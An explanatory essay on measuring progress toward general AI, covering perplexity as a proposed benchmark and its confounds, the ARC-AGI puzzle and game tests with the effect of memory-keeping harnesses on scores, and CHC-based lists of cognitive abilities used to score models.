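The murderer's name has almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects. Working out who did it raises the probability of the right name from 1/8 to nearly 1, which lowers the log-perplexity by about 0.00002. Raising the probability of each of the book's 5,000 commas from 0.500 to 0.505 would lower it by more than twenty times as much. A small fall in loss can therefore reflect either a large gain in understanding or slightly better punctuation.

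### Prediction and compression

A good predictor can also compress text. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the slice for the actual first token, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and so on. With the three probabilities above, the final slice has a width of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. The sender transmits a binary number inside that slice, and the receiver retraces the divisions to recover the text.

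A slice of width 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits to specify, and the whole message needs at most two extra bits. In general, the compressed length is almost exactly the cross-entropy multiplied by the number of tokens, converted to bits. Conversely, a compressor that uses L bits to encode a continuation in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−L), so any compressor can serve as a predictor.

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a volunteer to guess a passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter, and to keep guessing each letter until they got it right. The volunteer got 79 of 102 characters on the first guess. Shannon pointed out that an identical twin who would make the same guesses could reconstruct the passage from the number of guesses each character took. From further experiments, he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter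 when the reader has seen the previous 100 letters, compared with 4.75 bits if all 27 characters were equally likely.

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, founded a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. The current version uses a billion bytes of text. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, so entrants gain nothing by hiding a copy of the text in it. By late 2024 the record was about 111 million bytes, a ninth of the original size. The winning programs are specialized compressors that cannot hold a conversation, partly because the rules limit memory and computing time too tightly for a large language model.

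OpenAI researchers who worked on GPT-4.5 also described pretraining as compression, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools. They reasoned that a model can predict unseen data well only if it has found structure in the data. This is a good argument that such a model has done more than memorize, but it does not establish what kind of structure the model has found, and some of the structure in text is spelling, layout and cliché.

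In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even small versions of GPT-3 at predicting the next token of ordinary web text. Those models were far from general, so beating people at this task is not sufficient for general intelligence. It is also not necessary, since people have general intelligence without predicting text as well as these models do.

### Pachocki's proposal

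Still, the measure might track progress toward general intelligence even if the human score on it means little. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that perplexity could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" and released the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He also proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross them only after reaching set milestones in understanding and monitoring their systems.

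Pachocki linked levels of log-perplexity to particular abilities. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, as is usual for training loss. The third column gives the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
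| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The test data are code from OpenAI's codebase. The Hindustan Times described them as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Perplexity varies so much with the test that these values can't be compared with scores on other text. *Evaluation*, an online tutorial, reports that GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, and 1.92 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Pachocki acknowledged that skill at predicting code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI had trained them on. He chose the code because OpenAI relies on it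 most to judge its current pretraining.

He also named four limits of the measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture advances made outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable even in principle.

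The lowest possible log-perplexity on this code is unknown, so it is hard to judge how large an improvement is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 31% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.5, but 14% if it were 0.2. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, but nobody can say how large those leaps will be without knowing where the floor is.

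### What the loss leaves out

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's chart, although GPT-5.2 is nearly three years newer and can do far more. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have scores similar to each other. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the base model was finished.

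DeepSeek's R1-Zero is another example. Its large gains in competition mathematics came from reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model, so a chart of base models would not have shown them.

Pachocki answers that later training draws out abilities already latent in the base model. He writes that GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led researchers to build reasoning models. On this account, perplexity measures what a model could do with the right further training, and GPT-5.2 shows what had been possible with a base model about as good as GPT-4's.

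Another DeepSeek experiment gives this answer some support. The company applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a much smaller base model, with 32 billion parameters, and it reached only 47.0% on the exam where R1-Zero had scored 71.0%. The quality of the base model therefore seems to limit what this kind of training can achieve. But the same small model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on worked solutions from the company's strongest reasoning model. The two trained versions differed greatly in ability even though they started from the same base model, with the same perplexity.

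The idea of latent ability can also make the claim impossible to test. If every skill a model gains after pretraining counts as already present, no improvement at constant perplexity could be evidence against the measure. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same further training to base models with different losses and checking whether those with lower losses end up more capable.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and stressed that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. His claim is narrower than Pachocki's and easier to defend, because it concerns only the base model.

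In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, though they do not claim to have shown this. If so, the abilities that matter most could arrive with no change in perplexity.

### The acceleration in 2026

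In an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the chart's data (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the acceleration might be an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this, though he noted that OpenAI had admitted to having little held-out data.

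A small test set is a problem mainly if it is unrepresentative. Every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all the scores similarly.

A more specific concern is that OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a tokenizer that uses fewer, longer tokens raises the score even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new one split code into 3% fewer tokens, a score of 0.91 would become 0.94, enough to cancel more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the improvement between GPT-4 and its successors. Tokenizers would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed them again.

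A change in training data could explain some of that fall. A developer that trains a new model on more code, or on code more like its own, will lower the loss on this test even if the model is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) faced the same problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which compared small models trained on public datasets from different years. They decided that loss on a fixed test set was not a fair way to compare models trained on different data, so they used ten benchmarks instead, mostly multiple-choice. By that measure, better data had improved computing efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs and training methods had improved it 3.7-fold. If data matters this much, even OpenAI's models may be hard to compare with one another, since the company has presumably changed its training data many times since GPT-3.5.

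A real acceleration could also have ordinary causes. The forum commenter gw argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once, with much more computing power. Pachocki also credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. If gw is right, the bend in the chart reflects one company's recovery from a setback, and other developers' curves may not show it.

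Comparing models from different companies is harder, but possible if the companies cooperate. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had said laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman suggested that companies report bits per byte, which divides a model's total prediction loss on a text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes, and so doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Larsen and colleagues thought an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

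They were more concerned about cheating. A highly capable model that never produces the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test would give the model infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company trying to stay under a limit might find subtler ones. Poor prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks ability if its developer has a reason to hide that ability.

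According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. A model predicts a page that repeats a popular misconception best when it assigns the misconception a high probability. The same model may also be able to give the correct answer elsewhere, but its perplexity on that page does not measure this.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Independent researchers have checked whether models with lower loss also do better on benchmarks. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested about 30 public language models from different organizations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recently collected web pages, Python code and mathematical papers, which let them compare models with different tokenizers. They then compared these results with the models' average scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.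 In each area, scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

This is strong evidence that base models that predict text better also tend to be more capable, even when different companies built them. It is weaker evidence that a single prediction test can measure general intelligence, because the researchers matched the text to the skill, using code for coding and mathematical papers for mathematics. OpenAI's chart uses code alone, yet Pachocki draws conclusions from it about mathematics and cybersecurity.

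Also in 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on a range of benchmarks, whatever their size. On some difficult tests, including MMLU, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. This fits Pachocki's description of abilities that appear at certain levels of loss. However, the 2.2 threshold is specific to the study's training data and tokenizer, so it can't be converted to OpenAI's loss scale.

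Other experiments found exceptions. Hong Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that models with the same pretraining loss could differ in how well they learned later tasks. Larger models sometimes did better than smaller ones with equal loss. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies that tried to predict benchmark scores from the loss of smaller models. Scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly minor changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

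These results are compatible if lower loss improves average performance across many tasks while performance on individual tasks varies. Huang's team averaged several benchmarks in each area, which smooths out much of this variation. Such averages are less helpful for predicting whether the next model will be able to do one particular thing.

### Forecasts made in advance

Developers have made some successful forecasts from smaller models. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss on the company's internal code from models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. In 2024 Meta predicted its largest Llama 3 model's score on a multiple-choice science benchmark by forecasting the probability the model would give to the correct answers and converting this into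 a score. The predicted score was slightly too low.

In both cases the developers already had the test and had seen how scores on it changed across smaller models. Predicting a new kind of ability is much harder. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities he lists would appear at those levels of perplexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

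The thresholds in Pachocki's essay therefore put abilities in order only after they had appeared. Any quantity that had improved steadily since 2022 could give the same order. Release dates would too, because fluent conversation came before useful reasoning, and useful reasoning came before new mathematics. Perplexity and release dates rank GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differently, and in that case release dates are a better guide to what the finished systems could do.

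It is also unclear whether a log-perplexity of 0.76 caused the mathematical breakthrough. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the results came when it switched to a better model. The further training may have improved along with the base model. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the older base model the same further training as the newer one and test it on the same problems.

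Pachocki's forecast of major new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 is a genuine prediction, but a very loose one. He says he doesn't know what the abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet, so almost any impressive result could count as a success. OpenAI could make the forecast more precise by publishing a list of tasks that its current models fail and that it expects a model at 0.70 to pass. There is little time to do this, because at the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months.

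## Learning unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI tests

A model's loss on computer code can fall just because its developer trained it on more code. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that every test of a particular skill has a similar weakness, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they want at a task they know about in advance. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue, or supply unlimited training data.

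He imagined a simple program that stores past situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it could master any video game, but it would be almost helpless at anything else. OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2, was a real example of skill gained through massive training. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to win within days.

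A person who plays chess well must have been able to learn it, but a chess program may play well only because its engineers built the skill into it. Chollet concluded that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the ability to learn many kinds of new tasks.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what a system already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. A simplified version of his formula is

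intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of skill × GD ÷ (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, meaning how much of the task a system must work out for itself because its training did not cover it. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant experience it got while learning. The full formula also gives each task a weight and allows for the different courses of training a system might receive.

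Suppose two systems become equally good at a game with a GD of 0.6, and both start with a P of 0.1. The first needs an E of 0.2 and the second needs 2.9. (These numbers are invented.) With skill counted as 1, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 2.9) = 0.2. The two would score the same on an ordinary test of skill, but the first is ten times as intelligent on Chollet's measure.

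Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because their full definitions depend on the shortest program that solves a task, as Legg and Hutter's measure of complexity does. Chollet offered his definition as one that could guide research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence.

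### Core knowledge and a grid puzzle

A fair comparison between people and machines has to start them with similar knowledge. Chollet proposed using only what people seem to know innately, and took his list from a theory in developmental psychology called core knowledge:

- **Objects:** things hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact.
- **Agents:** some things have goals and act efficiently to reach them.
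- **Numbers:** people can compare, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Space:** people understand distance, direction, and whether one thing is inside another.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow the same rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The example below is smaller and easier than most. Dots are black cells, G is green and Y is yellow.

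```
Example 1            Example 2              Test
.....    .....       GGGG..    GGGG..       .GGGG.
.GGG.    .GGG.       G..G..    GYYG..       .G..G.
.G.G. -> .GYG.       GGGG.. -> GGGG..       .G.GG. -> ?
.GGG.    .GGG.       ...G.G    ...G.G       .GGG..
.....    .....       ...GGG    ...GGG       ....GG
```

The rule that fits both examples is that any black area completely enclosed by green turns yellow. A solver might first guess that the middle cell turns yellow, but that fits only the first example. Another guess is that a black cell turns yellow if it has green to its left and right. That fails in the second example, where one such cell near the bottom stays black because it is open at the top. In the test grid, three cells turn yellow, two in the second row and one in the third.

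Solving this requires the concepts of objects, inside and outside, but no words or schooling. The real grids go up to 30 by 30 cells with ten colours, and every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old rules should help little.

### The first two versions

Most people can solve many of these puzzles, but not all. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people online, using the public puzzles from the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. On average, participants solved 76% of the training puzzles and 64% of the harder evaluation puzzles.

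Programs did much worse for years, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. Larger language models did little better than smaller ones, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024. That year's competition winners reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a program briefly trains on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

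In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview reached 88% by reasoning at great length before it answered. ARC Prize said in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that readers would need to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities. It later reported in *analyzing o3 with arc agi* that, according to OpenAI, the model's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The hidden puzzles had different rules, but the model had already seen the format in training.

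ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years. The Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but rules that take several steps to work out. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the Foundation kept only those that people had solved. People needed about five minutes for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

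The costs of these systems varied as much as their scores. The ARC-AGI-1 figures below come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and the ARC-AGI-2 figures come from ARC Prize (2025).

| Version | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3-preview (December 2024) | 75% | $200 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3-preview with more computing | 88% | over $1,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 75% | $0.49 |
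| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 37.6% | $2.20 |

The cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 400-fold in eleven months. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that costs differed more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy. Chollet's formula leaves out computing cost, but a very expensive success can mean that a system tried an enormous number of answers.

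A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a small model of 4 billion parameters, test-time training, and many practice puzzles that the team generated by computer. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's award for the best paper, is much smaller. It has about 7 million parameters and scored roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It can't do the broad range of tasks that a language model can, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general intelligence.

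By July 2026, less than a year and a half after ARC-AGI-2 was released, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on it and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In March 2026 the Foundation replaced the puzzles with games, which the player has to learn about by acting rather than seeing everything at once as in a grid puzzle. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions are no advantage.

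The Foundation tells a model, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go".

They also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The Foundation made the rest harder and keeps them private. Their rules overlap little with those of the public games.

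In the human tests, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the Foundation considered it for the final set only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put reliable human performance above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible given the scoring rule.

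The rule compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed that level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

The baseline excludes people who gave up, so a typical player can easily fall short of it. Because of the squaring, someone who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25%. In a 2025 preview competition, the Foundation had seen why it was useful to penalize wasted actions. The winner, a small neural network, scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and trying them until it happened to win.

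Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 to 5/15. Suppose people take 20 actions on each level, and a model takes 20, 25 and 40 on the first three before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 20%. A model gets a small bonus for beating the human baseline, but the bonus can't make up for levels it didn't finish.

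The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scores were then measured against the second-best of ten human players. After the Foundation switched to a more typical player as the baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 led its April figures with 0.50%. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7% for that game, so the models were failing to do even that in most games.

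Scores then rose quickly, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these scores are on the private games used to test companies' models, with no specially made software.

### The effect of the harness

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports tests with two harnesses, which differ mainly in what the model can remember.

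The Standard harness keeps the notes a model writes in its visible replies but discards its private reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI explained that the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold no more than about 42 full screens, and some levels take a person 50 actions.

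The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the history gets too long, it summarises the older part, a process called compaction. OpenAI designed these features for its models' ordinary work and uses them in its own products.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
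|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored nearly 97% even at the lowest setting. The amount of information it retained between turns affected its score far more than the amount of reasoning it did per move. Retaining more also cost less, because the model didn't have to work out the game again each turn. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

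There is a good case for treating memory as part of the system. A person who forgot what they were thinking after every move would play badly too. OpenAI's customers can use the model with these features, so a score without them describes a system that few people need to use. The features also contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings that a company had not developed for the test and that all its customers could use.

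He ruled out harnesses made for the games, and the Foundation's own experiments show why. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games, so its help came partly from their knowledge of what such games were like. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

But Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company uses its own settings. A difference between two scores may then come from the models or from how well each company's software manages their memory. Outsiders can't read the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so they can't check what it contributes. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

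In July, OpenAI turned on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%. However, OpenAI's figure was for the easier public games and Opus 5's was for private ones, so the two scores don't show which model was better.

Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of whether the complete system can learn these games. Its 62.7% is better for comparisons with Opus 5 in July or the models of March, because that score and theirs were all obtained with the same minimal harness. Both figures are far above any from the spring, so the choice between them affects only the size of the improvement.

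Astra learned the games efficiently as well as completely. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games. Astra's efficiency may come from its notes, where it recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact code of its own, which it used to plan several moves ahead.

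### Visual grids

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ARC-AGI tests may measure aptitude for only one kind of puzzle. People see the games as coloured pictures, while models receive each grid as text, so some of the early gap between human and model scores may have come from perception.

*DiG-bench* (2026) tested this idea with five new games that copied the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. Five games are a small sample, but the result suggests that the model was better at discovering rules than its official score implied.

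The Foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game using the Duke harness and the same text grids. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the harness let the model run code on the screens it had seen, and the model could have used that code for some of the perception.

Astra's success is harder to dismiss this way, because it handled the grids. But this does not show that it would learn equally well from speech, a video or a set of accounts.

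### Training for the test

Companies can prepare their models for these puzzles even though the test items are secret. A model can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether companies intended it or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although nobody had told it the colour code or mentioned ARC-AGI.

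ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its private games differ from the public ones, but preparation can still help. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public, and The Decoder reports that the model did much worse on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It only tied with two other leading models on Witness, and it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this fitted training on games of the same genre, although his test can't establish what Anthropic did.

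ARC-AGI-3 counts only a model's actions within a game, but the denominator of Chollet's formula also includes any practice on similar games before the test. Companies don't publish how much of that practice their models had. Two models could both score 60%, one after a million practice games and the other after none, and the second would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before, but not on that scale.

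The size of Astra's lead over the human baseline is therefore weak evidence about whether it learns more efficiently than people overall. Its score is still substantial evidence that it can learn new games of this general kind, even if OpenAI trained it on other such games. A good result on very different private games, such as those in Witness, would strengthen that evidence.

### Predicting useful work

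A low ARC-AGI-3 score has been a poor guide to what a model can do. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it was already excellent at programming, and OpenAI credited it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding math problem. This is consistent with Chollet's definition, because a system that knows a lot can do useful work without learning new things efficiently.

The Foundation claims more predictive value for the earlier versions. ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and these models later made AI programming tools much more useful. The test therefore detected an important change early, but one success does not show that the next jump in scores will matter as much, particularly now that companies know the format.

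Results from October 2026 offer little evidence that Astra's lead at unfamiliar games carries over to paid work. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* lists scores on the Vals Index, which combines tests in fields such as finance, law and coding, weighted by each sector's share of the American economy. Astra scored 63.1%, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.0%. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

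ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. An employee asked to improve a failing product has none of these advantages and may have to decide what counts as an improvement.

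## Two lists of cognitive abilities used to measure AGI

Learning unfamiliar games is only one part of general intelligence. One way to test all of it is to list the abilities that make it up and then find tests for each. Two research groups have published such lists. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors based theirs on the theory behind modern intelligence tests, while researchers at Google DeepMind drew more widely on psychology and neuroscience.

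### CHC theory and the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field. The paper takes its categories from research on people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

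That research led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists who looked for patterns in test scores. Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, jigsaw puzzles and picturing rotated shapes. Their vocabulary and general knowledge scores might correlate at 0.7, as might their scores on the two spatial tests, while vocabulary and jigsaw scores correlate at only 0.3. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of correlated scores, would suggest one verbal ability and one spatial ability. The verbal and spatial scores still rise together to some extent, which suggests a more general ability behind both.

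CHC theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. McGrew's list includes smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors left out.

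"A Definition of AGI" gives each of ten broad abilities 10% of a total "AGI score" to reward breadth. Long-term memory gets 20% because storage and retrieval count as separate abilities. McGrew's list had counted them as one, though later versions of CHC theory also separate them.

The paper then divides each 10% among narrower abilities and gives sample questions for them. The 10% for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of 4% for induction, 2% for deduction, 2% for understanding what other people believe, 1% for planning and 1% for adaptation. A question about other people's beliefs asks whether a shopper carrying a closed can of Pringles is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. The planning question asks for a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights. For adaptation, the paper suggests the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person works out an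 unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

These questions are only examples. The paper specifies tasks, and graders can use whatever tests are best at the time, so the definition doesn't become useless when one benchmark is saturated. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two graders may give the same system different scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

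### GPT-4 and GPT-5

The paper scores two systems, with GPT-5 in the "Auto" mode that decides for itself how long to reason.

| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the difference between nominal and real interest rates | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
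| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
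| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work still quotes that figure.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 still scored zero on adaptation, visual reasoning, and avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements).

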